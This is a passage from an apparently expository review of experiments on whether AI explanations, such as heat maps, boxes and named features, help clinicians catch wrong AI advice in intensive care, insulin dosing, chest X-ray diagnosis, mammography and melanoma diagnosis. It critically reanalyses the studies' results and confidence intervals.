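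Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, asked 86 intensive-care doctors to prescribe both drugs for patients described on a computer. For each case, the doctor saw either the patient's data alone or the data with one of three additions: the doses other doctors had given to similar patients, the AI Clinician's suggestion, or that suggestion with an explanation. The researchers measured how far the average prescription for a patient moved from what doctors chose when they saw the data alone. They planted no errors and did not classify any dose as right or wrong.

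The AI's suggestion changed doctors' fluid doses by 90 millilitres an hour without an explanation and by 85 with one. It changed vasopressor doses by 0.05 micrograms per kilogram per minute with or without an explanation. Adding an explanation therefore did not measurably increase the AI's influence. Doctors spent about as long on cases with an explanation (83 seconds) as on those with the suggestion alone (79 seconds).

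The AI Clinician sorts patients into 750 groups and assigns a dose to each group. Its explanation listed the five features on which the patient most resembled the average member of their group. This could show why the system had put the patient in that group, but not why the dose suited the group. Some doctors commented that the listed features made no physiological sense. On average, doctors rated the explanations about 2 out of 5 for usefulness, and those who rated them higher did not follow the explained suggestions more closely.

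Sivaraman and colleagues tested the same model on 24 intensive-care clinicians who reasoned aloud. Explanations made them more confident in their decisions and improved their opinion of the AI, but did not seem to affect how often they agreed with it. Some ignored it throughout, and others accepted at least part of every recommendation. Many did something in between, which the researchers call negotiation. They followed one part of the advice and adjusted or postponed another. For instance, a doctor might give the suggested fluids but wait an hour before raising the vasopressor. Most diagnostic experiments count a decision as "followed" or "rejected", which misses this partial influence.

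### A simulated ward with unsafe advice

The Imperial group then tested deliberate errors in a simulated intensive-care room with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025, *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*). Each of the 38 physicians assessed six patients with sepsis, prescribed both drugs, saw a recommendation on a large screen, and then prescribed again. They also said whether they would stop the recommended dose if a machine were about to give it automatically.

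The researchers invented all the recommendations. Each physician received six, two of them unsafe, which the researchers defined as an extreme overdose or underdose. One unsafe recommendation was to sharply increase the vasopressor dose for a patient who already had high blood pressure and infected, leaking heart valves. Other doctors who tried out the cases agreed with 93% of the safe and unsafe labels. The errors in this study were therefore doses that nearly any specialist would call dangerous. This is a firmer standard than the antidepressant ratings, but it makes the errors easier to spot.

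Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, analysed where the physicians looked by counting fixations, moments when the eye holds still on one spot. All the physicians wore eye-tracking glasses, but the data were usable for only 19.

| Response to the recommendation | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Would stop the dose | 29% | 83% |
| Asked for a senior or second opinion | 36% | 57% |
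| Average change in vasopressor dose (micrograms per kilogram per minute) | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Average change in fluid dose (millilitres per hour) | 80 | 40 |
| Fixations on the AI screen | 704 | 962 |
| Fixations on the explanations | 75 | 94 |

Physicians would have let the unsafe dose go ahead in 17% of cases, or about 13 of 76. The paper's abstract gives a rejection rate of 92%, which also counts physicians who did not stop the dose but asked for a senior opinion. Counting them is reasonable, since a senior colleague would probably have caught the error. But the abstract compares this 92% with 29% for safe advice, which counts only doses the physicians would have stopped. It would be fairer to compare the 29% with 83%, the share of unsafe doses they would have stopped.

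Most physicians resisted dangerous advice and held to their decisions. For one of the two unsafe recommendations, the nurse made up to three scripted attempts to change the physician's mind, and only two physicians, both junior, switched from stopping the dose to accepting it. More of them would probably have missed subtler errors. The researchers had also told the physicians that nobody had yet tested the system on patients in real time, which gave them good reason to be cautious.

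A physician can stop a dose the AI recommends and still be influenced by it. Unsafe recommendations changed the vasopressor doses physicians prescribed much more than safe ones did, because the unsafe doses were so far from what physicians had first prescribed. Festor and colleagues also calculated the proportion of the gap between their first dose and the AI's that physicians closed when they prescribed again, and found no significant difference between safe and unsafe advice. The physicians most influenced by the unsafe advice tended to be those who asked for help. A hospital that counts only rejected recommendations would miss this influence on the doses physicians choose themselves.

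The screen showed four explanations with every recommendation:

- a sentence on how much better the model rated its dose than the alternatives
- the predicted change in the patient's risk of dying soon
- the five most important pieces of patient data
- the three past patients who had most influenced the model

Nagendran and colleagues found no clear sign that physicians studied explanations more closely when the advice looked wrong, which one would expect them to do if explanations helped them catch errors. The researchers concluded that almost all of the extra attention went to the recommendation itself. Physicians also did not look back at the chart or the monitor more often after seeing an unsafe dose.

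In the eye-tracking data, physicians fixated on the explanations about 25% more often when the advice was unsafe, but with 19 people, a difference of that size could easily be chance. The researchers acknowledge that the sample was too small to detect a real difference.

A more serious problem is that physicians saw the same list of important data and the same past patients for a given case whether the recommended dose was sensible or dangerous. These explanations had not been generated to fit the unsafe dose, so at best a physician might have noticed the mismatch. Physicians who glanced at them and went back to the alarming dose were arguably using their time well. Every physician was also given explanations, so the experiment cannot show whether explanations raised or lowered the 83%. It shows that physicians can reject extreme doses using their own knowledge, but not how a better explanation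 would have affected their decisions.

Nagendran and colleagues kept the explanations the same to avoid adding another variable to a small study. They describe the experiment that would settle the matter, with safe and unsafe advice each paired with a good explanation, a poor one or none. They also cite a study of people who were not clinicians, in which an explanation made advice more influential regardless of its quality. If clinicians behave the same way, they mainly treat an explanation as a sign that the advice deserves trust, and improving its content would not help them catch errors.

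### Shuffled explanations for insulin doses

Few experiments have given clinicians deliberately bad explanations. In *Imperfections of XAI* (short for explainable AI), Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues write that researchers have studied wrong AI advice but neglected wrong explanations. One exception is a Shanghai study by He, Ying and colleagues (2026), *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, which tested a system that recommends insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. Its explanation lists the ten factors that most affected the dose, such as the previous day's blood glucose, and how strongly each raised or lowered it. Doctors had helped refine the method until its explanations agreed with medical knowledge.

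Eight clinicians, four junior and four more experienced, set insulin doses for 40 cases in three rounds at least a week apart. They worked first without AI, then with the AI's recommended dose, and finally with the dose and its explanation. The study defined error as the distance from a dose chosen by a panel of three specialists. The average error fell from 1.14 units to 1.01 with the dose alone and 0.89 with the dose and explanation. The second drop was not statistically significant. Confidence rose from 7.18 to 7.79 to 8.49 on a ten-point scale.

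In ten cases, the researchers replaced the explanation in the final round with a faulty one. They shuffled the factors and their effects, so that a factor could appear with another factor's effect, and experts checked that none of the resulting statements was medically plausible. The AI's dose stayed on the screen, and nobody told the clinicians that anything had changed. The benefit of the explanations shrank and sometimes reversed, particularly for junior clinicians.

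This suggests that clinicians, or at least the junior ones, read the explanations and reacted to their content. If they had treated an explanation only as a sign of trustworthiness, shuffling its content would have made no difference. This is weak evidence against applying the result from non-clinicians to doctors. Ten cases and eight clinicians make 80 decisions, half of them by four juniors, so one or two people who reacted strongly could have produced the pattern. The rounds also always came in the same order, and the benefit that the faulty explanations removed was small, at least in accuracy.

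The result is harder to interpret because the researchers used a benefit score that combined accuracy with confidence, rather than comparing dosing errors directly. A clinician who reads that high blood glucose is a reason to give less insulin ought to trust the system less. If that clinician kept the same dose but felt less sure of it, the score could fall even though the patient's treatment was no worse.

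The insulin test also reverses the situation explanations are meant to help with, in which the advice is wrong. The antidepressant study used a wrong recommendation, but He and colleagues left the recommended insulin dose alone and corrupted only the reasons for it. The test can therefore suggest that a bad explanation makes good advice less useful, but not whether a good explanation helps clinicians recognise bad advice. A junior clinician who saw that the reasons were nonsense and moved away from a sound dose would have used the explanation as intended, by trusting the advice less, and the patient would have received a worse dose.

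## The 2023 JAMA trial of biased AI and heat maps

A trial at the University of Michigan tested the situation that proponents of explanations have in mind, in which the advice is wrong and the explanation shows why. The insulin experiment had instead paired sound advice with bad reasons. Sarah Jabbour, Michael Sjoding, Jenna Wiens and colleagues published the Michigan trial in JAMA in December 2023 as *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They gave 457 hospital clinicians advice from AI models, some of them deliberately biased, and randomly assigned about half of the clinicians to also see heat maps.

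The team hypothesized that biased models would reduce clinicians' accuracy and that heat maps would help them recover part of it, according to the trial's registration record as reproduced on the website Syfrah.

### Nine patients with respiratory failure

All nine cases described hospital patients with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs cannot get enough oxygen into the blood. Its three common causes are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term disease that restricts airflow. A patient can have any combination of the three, or none, according to *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), a later experiment by Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues on withholding unreliable predictions. Blood tests and chest X-rays often fail to identify the cause, and patients often get the wrong treatment at first,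 so clinicians had good reason to want a second opinion.

The participants were physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states who treat such patients in hospital. Their median age was 34. They took part online between April 2022 and January 2023, and 418 of the 457 finished all nine cases. For each case, they read the patient's symptoms, examination findings and laboratory results and looked at a chest X-ray. They then judged how likely each of the three diseases was to be a cause and chose treatments. Accuracy was the share of their judgments about the diseases that matched the reference diagnosis.

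Every clinician began with two cases without AI to set a baseline. The next six came with AI scores. In three of them, all the scores came from standard models, which the team had trained to be reasonably accurate. In the other three, one score came from a biased model. According to Live Science's *Biased AI can make doctors' diagnoses less accurate*, the advice in the ninth case came from a hypothetical colleague who was always right.

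The AI scored each disease from 0 to 100. One group of 231 clinicians saw only the scores. The other 226 also saw a Grad-CAM heat map over the X-ray for any disease that scored above 50. Nobody told the clinicians which scores were biased.

Because assignment was random, comparing the two groups on biased cases separates the effect of the heat maps from the harm of the bad advice. Readers of the antidepressant experiment often confused these effects.

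### How the researchers built the biased models

A systematically biased model makes consistent errors because it relies on an irrelevant feature, such as the patient's age. The team used three such models.

| Disease | Patients to whom the biased model always gave a high score |
|---|---|
| Pneumonia | Aged 80 or older |
| Heart failure | Body mass index (BMI) of 30 or more |
| COPD | X-ray altered with an image-processing filter |

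Each clinician encountered only one of these biases, in three cases. The scores for the other two diseases in those cases came from the standard models.

Real networks can pick up biases of this kind by accident. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, studied X-rays from 1,296 patients with respiratory failure. A network could identify a patient's sex from a single image with a score of 0.96, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It could also detect older patients, patients with a high BMI and images that had been processed in particular ways.

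The team then skewed the training data so that patients with a disease also tended to share one of these attributes. The networks used the attribute as a shortcut, and when it always accompanied the disease, they often detected the attribute instead. A network that learned to recognise heart failure from X-rays skewed towards patients over 63 scored only 0.66 on a group of patients without that skew. A training method that discouraged the shortcut raised the score to 0.84.

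The pneumonia model in the JAMA trial was an extreme version of this failure. The team trained it to predict age and presented it to clinicians as a predictor of pneumonia, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. In the article, the model's heat map for a patient without pneumonia highlights the collar bones, chest bones and vertebrae, because low bone density is a sign of age. The standard model's heat map for a patient with pneumonia highlights part of a lung. Since pneumonia is a lung infection, a map that highlights only bone is a strong sign that the score is worthless. Some clinicians who saw the bone map diagnosed pneumonia anyway.

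The researchers meant the flaw to be easy to see. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the biased models' heat maps focused entirely on areas unrelated to the disease, and that the team had expected clinicians to notice this and disregard the scores.

But a heat map shows only which parts of an image influenced a model's output. Nothing on the bone map indicates age, so a clinician could see that the model had not used the lungs without realizing that it was estimating age. The COPD model's bias may have been harder to detect, because a filter can change a whole image and a map of regions has no obvious way to show that.

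The biased scores were also plausible. Older people get pneumonia more often, so a high score for an 85-year-old looks reasonable to anyone who doesn't study the heat map. The score would sometimes be right, because the age model gave every patient over 80 a high score, including those who had pneumonia. Clinicians' accuracy with the biased models is therefore not quite the same as their accuracy when the advice is wrong, and may understate the harm of the wrong scores.

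### Diagnoses and treatments under biased advice

Without AI, clinicians were right in 73.0% of their judgments (95% confidence interval, 68.3% to 77.8%). Standard models improved their accuracy slightly, while biased models greatly reduced it.

| AI advice | Accuracy | Change from baseline (percentage points) | 95% interval for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model, scores only | 75.9% | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
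| Standard model, with heat maps | 77.4% | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model, scores only | 61.7% | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model, with heat maps | 63.9% | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

The biased scores explain the fall in accuracy much better than tiredness does. Tiredness could have lowered accuracy after the baseline cases, which always came first, but accuracy rose on the standard-model cases, which also came later.

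Most of the loss came from lower specificity, the share of patients without a disease whom clinicians correctly judged not to have it. Clinicians more often diagnosed diseases that patients did not have, as would be expected when all three biases pushed scores up.

Wrong diagnoses led to wrong treatments. Live Science reports that clinicians chose the correct treatment 70.3% of the time without AI and 55.1% of the time with biased AI, whether or not they saw heat maps. The standard treatments are antibiotics for pneumonia, intravenous diuretics (drugs that remove fluid) for heart failure and steroids for COPD. A falsely high score could therefore lead a clinician to prescribe a drug for a disease the patient did not have.

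The standard models raised clinicians' accuracy by 4.4 points with heat maps and 2.9 points without them. Several news reports said that heat maps also made these models more helpful, but the 1.5-point difference could easily be due to chance, because each gain is uncertain by about 2.4 points either way.

On the averages in the table, AI advice without heat maps would raise accuracy overall as long as fewer than about one score in five was biased. That should not reassure a hospital, because a systematic bias concentrates its harm on one kind of patient. A hospital with few patients over 80 could gain accuracy on average from the age-biased model while giving many of those patients a false diagnosis of pneumonia. Khera, Simon and Ross (2023) make a similar point in *Automation Bias and Assistive AI*, the editorial that JAMA published with the trial. In passages quoted in AuntMinnie's *AI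 imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, they write that deferring to a model may benefit patients for whom it performs well and harm those for whom it does not.

### How much of the loss heat maps could have recovered

With the biased models, clinicians who saw heat maps were 2.3 percentage points more accurate than those who did not (95% interval −2.7 to 7.2; the rounded losses in the table differ by 2.2). The best estimate is therefore that heat maps recovered about a fifth of the 11.3-point loss that occurred without them.

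At the low end of the interval, heat maps would have increased the 11.3-point loss to 14.0 points, and at the high end they would have recovered 64% of it. That range is too narrow, because it treats the 11.3-point loss as exact, when it could plausibly be anywhere from 7.2 to 15.5 points. The trial therefore showed neither that heat maps protect clinicians from a biased model nor that they are useless.

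The published conclusion is stronger than that. The paper's abstract states that image-based explanations "did not mitigate this harmful effect", and the University of Michigan's article says that clinicians "aren't able to catch" bad advice even with an explanation. Yet the interval is compatible with the partial recovery the team hypothesized. It also includes a benefit of about 4.6 points, which is what explanations would provide here if they corrected 41% of errors, as in the earlier hypothetical example.

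The trial was large for this field but too small to reliably detect a modest benefit from heat maps. Judging from the width of the confidence interval, if heat maps recovered half of the loss, a trial of this size would find a statistically significant benefit only about 60% of the time. The team would have needed nine or ten times as many clinicians to reliably detect a true benefit of 2.3 points.

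The trial rules out the possibility that heat maps fully offset the harm from a biased model. Clinicians who saw a biased model's heat maps were still 9.1 points less accurate than they had been without AI, and even at the favourable end of the confidence interval they lost 4.9 points. A hospital with a model as biased as these would do better to switch it off than to add heat maps. This is the most important finding for regulators who count on clinicians to review the basis of a recommendation, and it holds whether or not heat maps help a little.

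The registration record dates from October 2023, nine months after the last clinician took part, so it doesn't prove that the team chose its hypothesis in advance. This is less worrying because the team didn't find the recovery it predicted, and it would probably not have predicted one if it had written the hypothesis to fit the data.

### Which of the four steps failed

The outcomes in the registration record all measure accuracy, either of diagnoses overall, of diagnoses for each disease, or of treatments. None measures whether a clinician looked at the heat map or doubted the model, so readers have to infer which step failed.

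The last of the four steps, reaching the right answer, was probably not the main obstacle. A clinician who rejected a high pneumonia score only had to decide whether the patient had pneumonia, not choose among dozens of diseases. Clinicians who ignored the biased scores should have been right about 73% of the time, as they were without AI. But they may have found the scores hard to ignore. In the intensive-care simulation, unsafe advice still seemed to influence the doses chosen by physicians who had refused to let a machine give the recommended dose.

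The heat maps for the age model revealed the error to someone who knew how to read them. Some clinicians may have skipped the maps, although each one was laid over an X-ray they needed to examine anyway, which makes it harder to miss than a separate panel of reasons.

The most likely remaining explanation is that participants didn't recognise the heat maps as a warning, and their limited knowledge of AI supports this. AuntMinnie reports that 66.7% of them didn't know that AI could be systematically biased based on patient demographics, and that only 31.6% had used clinical decision-support tools before. A clinician who has never heard that a model can mistake age for disease has no reason to see coloured bone on a heat map as a warning. They may take it for a quirk of the software, or assume that the model has found something in the bones that people can't see. Jabbour made a similar point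 in the University of Michigan's article, saying that the clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating.

The awareness figure is suggestive but not conclusive. If heat maps had fully undone the harm from biased AI for the third of clinicians who knew about bias, and done nothing for the rest, the overall benefit would have been about 3.8 points. That is close to the 2.3 points the trial found and well inside its confidence interval. But the result would look the same if awareness made no difference and heat maps helped a few clinicians, both aware and unaware. Telling these explanations apart would require comparing the accuracy of aware and unaware clinicians in each group, and a third of 226 people is a small sample for that.

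### Objections and replies

Critics of heat maps can reasonably argue that the trial tested a poor kind of explanation. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) provides some of the best evidence for this view. The researchers studied whether a heat map could indicate that a particular decision was wrong. They trained two neural networks on chest X-rays from one American hospital and tested them there, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi, for a total of 303,768 decisions per network.

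When radiologists marked the spot that best represented a finding, they hit the right area 88.8% of the time, compared with 57.5% for the peak of the better network's Grad-CAM map. Chapagai and colleagues also measured how strongly each map concentrated on the region around the heart and lungs. At the original hospital, this measure was almost useless for judging whether a positive finding was correct (0.484 for the better network, where 0.5 is guessing). In Hanoi it was of some use for that network, but less than the network's own confidence. Adding the measure to an error detector based on confidence improved the detector by at most 0.011 on the same scale.

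Nearly all of the better network's maps for positive findings concentrated on the chest, whether the finding was right or wrong, so an ordinary error tends to come with a plausible-looking map. The biased models in the JAMA trial produced maps that highlighted the wrong part of the body, which should be about the easiest kind of error to catch. If clinicians struggled with those errors, heat maps are unlikely to help them more with ordinary ones.

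The objection is stronger as a defence of other kinds of explanation, and Jabbour's team accepts this. According to Healthcare Dive, the researchers wrote that images might be a poor way to describe what a model is doing and that text might work better. A sentence such as "This score rests mainly on signs of the patient's age" would have spared clinicians from interpreting a heat map that highlighted bone. But writing that sentence would have required software that could identify what its score was based on, and the usual methods do not provide that information.

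Studies of other image explanations provide weak support for this result. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. Heat maps and similar methods tended to improve clinicians' opinion of a system, but their effect on decisions and automation bias was less clear. Some studies reported better results for explanations based on similar cases or medical concepts. The reviewers call the evidence overall methodologically fragile.

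The trial showed a heat map only when a disease scored above 50, so even a skilled clinician would have no map to check when a model wrongly gave a disease a lower score than that. In Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Wiens gives the example of a model trained on data in which doctors have underdiagnosed heart failure in women. The model comes to associate being female with a lower risk. It would give some women with heart failure a falsely low score, and the trial's display would show their clinicians no heat map. All three of the trial's biases raised scores, so its results do not cover missed diagnoses of this kind.

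Another weakness is that each clinician saw a biased model only three times, mixed in with accurate scores, and so had little chance to notice a pattern. A doctor who used the pneumonia model every day might eventually realise that it flagged every patient over 80, though patients could be harmed before then. Clinicians in the trial also had little time to build up trust in the AI, yet their accuracy still fell by 11 points.

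The researchers take the clinicians' lack of training more seriously than any other objection. According to Healthcare Dive, they think clinicians might need more experience with explanations and more training in using them, and Sjoding told Live Science that there was "still optimism" that specific training would help. This is plausible, since two-thirds of the clinicians in the trial did not know that a model could be biased in this way, but the trial did not test it. Nothing suggests that these clinicians were unusual, so their lack of training is a weak criticism of the trial as a test of current policy. If explanations work as a safeguard only after training, clinicians need to receive that training along with the explanations.

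Jabbour's team acknowledges that an online survey differs from clinical work, where some participants might have been more careful. Khera and colleagues, however, expect the time pressure that is usual in hospitals to make errors from automation bias worse. Both effects are probably real, and nobody has measured which is larger for heat maps. Jabbour's team also found harm in a later online experiment with 259 clinicians, in which inaccurate predictions without heat maps lowered the accuracy of treatment decisions from 62% to 50%.

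Jabbour puts more weight on preventing the problem than on helping clinicians spot it. She told The Hospitalist that researchers should validate models carefully to find biased behaviour before hospitals use them. A developer can find the age bias in an afternoon by comparing a model's scores for patients over and under 80 with their true diagnoses. This is much easier than spotting it as a clinician, who sees one patient and one heat map at a time.

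The trial mixed physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, but random assignment spread the professions across both groups. The mixture therefore cannot easily account for the harm from the biased AI or for the explanations' failure to reduce it, although it could hide a benefit confined to one profession. The absence of radiologists matters more. The researchers chose clinicians who make treatment decisions, and they concede that other clinicians might have understood the explanations better. Radiologists read chest X-rays all day and would be more likely to question a pneumonia heat map that highlighted the collar bones.

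## Image explanations for radiologists and dermatologists, from 2023

In the JAMA trial, general hospital clinicians had to work out what coloured bone on a heat map meant. Radiologists and dermatologists interpret images as part of their job, and an explanation can be much easier to read than a Grad-CAM map. Researchers have since tested these specialists with heat maps drawn by a radiologist, arrows and boxes that mark an abnormality, typical cases to compare with the patient's, and the names of visual features that dermatologists look for.

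Some of these explanations raised accuracy, but specialists also tend to become more accurate if they simply agree more often with an AI that is usually right. Only their accuracy when the AI is wrong can show whether they are catching more of its errors.

### Heat maps drawn by a radiologist

*The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations weaken the influence of suggested BI-RADS grades on radiologists. Dratsch, who had earlier measured the strength of that influence, also worked on this experiment. The researchers asked 92 radiologists to grade both breasts on 15 mammograms. They presented 30 suggested grades as coming from an AI and made eight of them wrong, six by one point and two by two points.

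One group could see only the suggestions. A second could also open a heat map, and a third could open both the heat map and a bar chart. The chart listed attributes such as the shape of a mass and the patient's age, and showed how far each had moved the suggestion towards benign or malignant. A senior radiologist had drawn the maps and rated the attributes, so the explanations had none of the technical faults of Grad-CAM.

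Radiologists gave the correct grade 78% of the time when the AI's suggestion was correct and 28% when it was wrong. The number of errors did not differ significantly between the three groups.

The 28% figure also covers four other groups, all of which could open both explanations. Six of the seven groups therefore had at least a heat map available, and most of their answers after a wrong suggestion were still wrong. It is harder to tell whether the explanations helped a little, because the 92 people were split into seven groups of about 13. A comparison of two such groups on the wrong suggestions would be uncertain by at least 12 percentage points either way.

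The study used four further groups to test the effect of attitudes toward AI. Before they began, some radiologists watched a video about the promise of medical AI, some about its pitfalls, some about both, and the rest watched no video. Their errors did not differ significantly either. This weakly suggests that a warning might not have helped the clinicians in the JAMA trial, although a general video about AI is much less than training in how to read a heat map.

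Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues also recorded what the radiologists clicked on, which shows where the explanations failed. When the bar chart was available, radiologists looked at it for more than two seconds in only 9% of cases. Most stopped at the first of the four steps, reading the explanation. They opened the heat map in 83% of cases, but the most common sequence was to open it before the AI's suggestion. In that order, a heat map shows a radiologist where to look but does little to test the suggestion. It was also poorly suited to revealing these errors, because most of the wrong grades were off by one point and a coloured region helps little in deciding whether a mass deserves a 3 or a 4.

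Overall, radiologists were right less often (64%) than the suggested grades (73%), and when they departed from a suggestion, they were wrong 70% of the time. They needed a way to tell which suggestions to reject, rather than more scepticism.

### Arrows, boxes and typical cases on chest X-rays

A mark on the image takes less effort to use than a bar chart. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (2023), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues tested 223 physicians on the chest X-rays from their 2021 experiment. Every case came with written findings and a diagnosis, and half also had arrows pointing to the area that supported the diagnosis. Arrows raised the accuracy of internal and emergency physicians by 5.7 percentage points (p = 0.042). Radiologists gained 3.4 points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.12).

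All the advice in this experiment was correct. A diagnosis counted as accurate if the physician agreed with the advice, so the 5.7 points measure only an increase in agreement. An arrow that made physicians more willing to accept any advice, correct or incorrect, would have produced the same result.

Gaube and colleagues used only correct advice in order to study an ideal case, and they call for tests with wrong advice. They suspect that their participants would also have accepted wrong advice, because physicians in both experiments did about equally well when given correct advice without arrows. This is a weak argument, since people may respond differently to wrong advice. The 2021 results are a better reason for concern, because physicians in that study often accepted wrong advice about the same X-rays.

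In an experiment published in 2024, researchers led from Johns Hopkins University showed the same set of cases to 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, and gave each one correct advice on six cases and wrong advice on two. Each physician saw only one kind of explanation, either boxes around the regions that supposedly led to the diagnosis or a typical X-ray of the suggested disease with a note that the AI had found the patient's image similar to it. Radiologists on the team prepared both kinds.

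| AI advice | Correct diagnoses with boxes | Correct diagnoses with a typical case |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

Boxes worked clearly better than typical cases when the advice was correct. When it was wrong, physicians were right about a quarter of the time with either explanation, and the 2.5-point difference is uncertain by about eight points. The X-ray mattered far more than the type of explanation. About half of the physicians still gave the right diagnosis when the AI mistook pneumonia for congestion of the lung's veins, but only 8 of 58 did when it mistook a rib fracture for a lung nodule. The fracture was hard to see in any case, since just over half of the physicians named it even when the AI was right.

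Every physician in the Johns Hopkins experiment received an explanation, so the experiment cannot show whether boxes or typical cases were better or worse than no explanation. Physicians in the 2021 experiment, who saw neither, did better after wrong advice. But this difference is not good evidence against the explanations, because the 2021 scoring was more lenient and 180 of the 220 physicians in the Johns Hopkins experiment were still in training.

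The Johns Hopkins team also measured how quickly physicians moved their final diagnosis toward the AI's or away from it, which it called simple trust. Boxes produced more simple trust than typical cases did, whether the advice was right or wrong. The researchers interpret this as reliance without checking, and warn that boxes could make physicians depend too much on the AI when it is wrong.

That interpretation is plausible, but simple trust is calculated by dividing agreement by time. Physicians spent about 20 seconds on wrong advice with boxes and about 24 seconds on wrong advice with a typical case, and some of the extra time must have gone to looking at the second X-ray. Since accuracy after wrong advice was nearly the same, most of the extra simple trust with boxes probably reflects speed. Physicians might have been faster because they checked the advice less or just because they had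 less to read. The kind of explanation had no significant effect on how useful they found the advice or how confident they were.

Another X-ray experiment gave a more encouraging result. In the medical part of *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, radiologists looked for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays. Those with explainable AI reached a balanced accuracy of 83.8%, compared with 79.1% for those whose AI gave no explanation. Balanced accuracy averages the share of diseased images a reader catches and the share of healthy images a reader clears. Both groups caught 90.4% of the diseased images, so the gain must have come from the healthy ones. The figures imply that radiologists cleared about 77% of these with explanations and about 68% without.

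This result could arise if explanations helped radiologists overrule the AI's false alarms, or if explanations made them more willing to believe the AI when it correctly found nothing. The averages do not distinguish between these possibilities, and they give no evidence that explanations helped radiologists find lesions.

### Explanations in dermatologists' own terms

If an AI only draws a box around what it found, the dermatologist must still guess what that was. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, built a system that also names what it found. Fourteen dermatologists had annotated 3,611 magnified images of melanomas and nevi (ordinary moles) with features from a fixed list, such as grey patterns or black dots at the edge. The system looks for these features and diagnoses melanoma if it finds at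 least two that indicate melanoma. It then names them in a sentence and outlines each one on the image.

This design avoids a common objection to heat maps, because the features the system names are the ones that determine its diagnosis. It should also make errors easier to spot, since a dermatologist can see when the system reports white lines on a mole that has none.

The team tested the system on 116 clinicians, who diagnosed images first without help, then with the system's diagnosis, and finally with its diagnosis and explanation. The system's diagnosis alone raised their balanced accuracy from 66.2% to 72.3%. Adding the explanation increased their confidence in their own diagnoses by about 12% and their trust in the system by about 18%, but did not significantly increase their accuracy.

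| Measure | With diagnosis only | With diagnosis and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the system, all images | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement with the system when it was wrong | 63.0% | 67.9% |

The last row shows the effect of wrong advice, and the errors were natural ones. Every lesion was either a melanoma or a nevus, so clinicians who disagreed with a wrong diagnosis were right. With wrong advice, their accuracy fell from 37% to about 32% when they saw the explanation. The drop was not statistically significant, with a confidence interval from a loss of 10.9 percentage points to a gain of 1.2. That leaves very little room for the explanations to have helped clinicians reject wrong diagnoses, whereas the JAMA trial left room for heat maps to help by as much as seven points. The explanations always came in the last phase, so practice or fatigue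 may have affected the comparison.

One reason such a checkable explanation fails may be that dermatologists do not agree on the features. Chanda and colleagues compared the features that pairs of clinicians chose to explain their diagnoses of the same image, and found an average overlap of 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1. The system's overlap with clinicians was about the same, at 0.27. A dermatologist who cannot see the white lines that the system reports may therefore treat this as the kind of disagreement they often have with colleagues rather than as evidence of a mistake.

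A follow-up study with a revised system did find a gain in accuracy. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, had 76 dermatologists diagnose 16 images each while an eye tracker followed their gaze. Their balanced accuracy was 79.9% with the diagnosis alone and 82.7% with the explanation (p = 0.013). The researchers suggest that the result differed from the first study's because the new system was more accurate and showed only the feature it was most confident about, and because the dermatologists no longer had to rate their trust and confidence for every image.

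Practice may also explain the gain. According to the 2024 preprint of the eye-tracking study, the dermatologists saw the same images in the same order both times, at least two weeks apart, and always received the explanations the second time. The team cites research showing that physicians remember medical images poorly, so they are unlikely to have recalled particular moles. They could still have improved at the task or become more used to the system, and a gain of 2.8 points is small enough for that to matter.

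The eye-tracking study did not report how often dermatologists were right when the system was wrong. For those cases it compared only the number of fixations, which did not differ significantly with and without explanations. Its other figures suggest that, among the 25 dermatologists who wore a dedicated eye tracker, the gain in accuracy came from agreeing with the system more. They agreed with it on 342 of 400 diagnoses without explanations and 355 with them, while their accuracy rose from 84.0% to 86.3%, or by about nine diagnoses. Because there were only two possible answers, this implies that they accepted a correct diagnosis about 11 more times and a wrong one about two more times.

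The 51 dermatologists tracked by webcam may have gained in a different way. Their accuracy rose by 3.2 points, but in the 353 diagnoses for which the eye-tracking analysis counted agreement, they agreed with the system 302 times without explanations and 303 times with them. If agreement was also stable in their other diagnoses, they must have become better at telling the system's correct diagnoses from its wrong ones, which is the purpose of explanations. The groups are too small to confirm this, but the team already has the data to count it directly.

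Both melanoma studies combined words with outlines, so neither can show which part of the explanation had an effect. Another dermatology experiment compared heat maps with written reasons.

### Why trust is a poor measure of catching errors

In the 2024 melanoma study, clinicians trusted the system more when it gave explanations, but they became, if anything, slightly worse at rejecting its wrong diagnoses. To catch errors, a clinician has to trust the AI less in the cases where it is wrong. A rise in average trust doesn't show whether that happens, and it may mean that the clinician is questioning the AI less.

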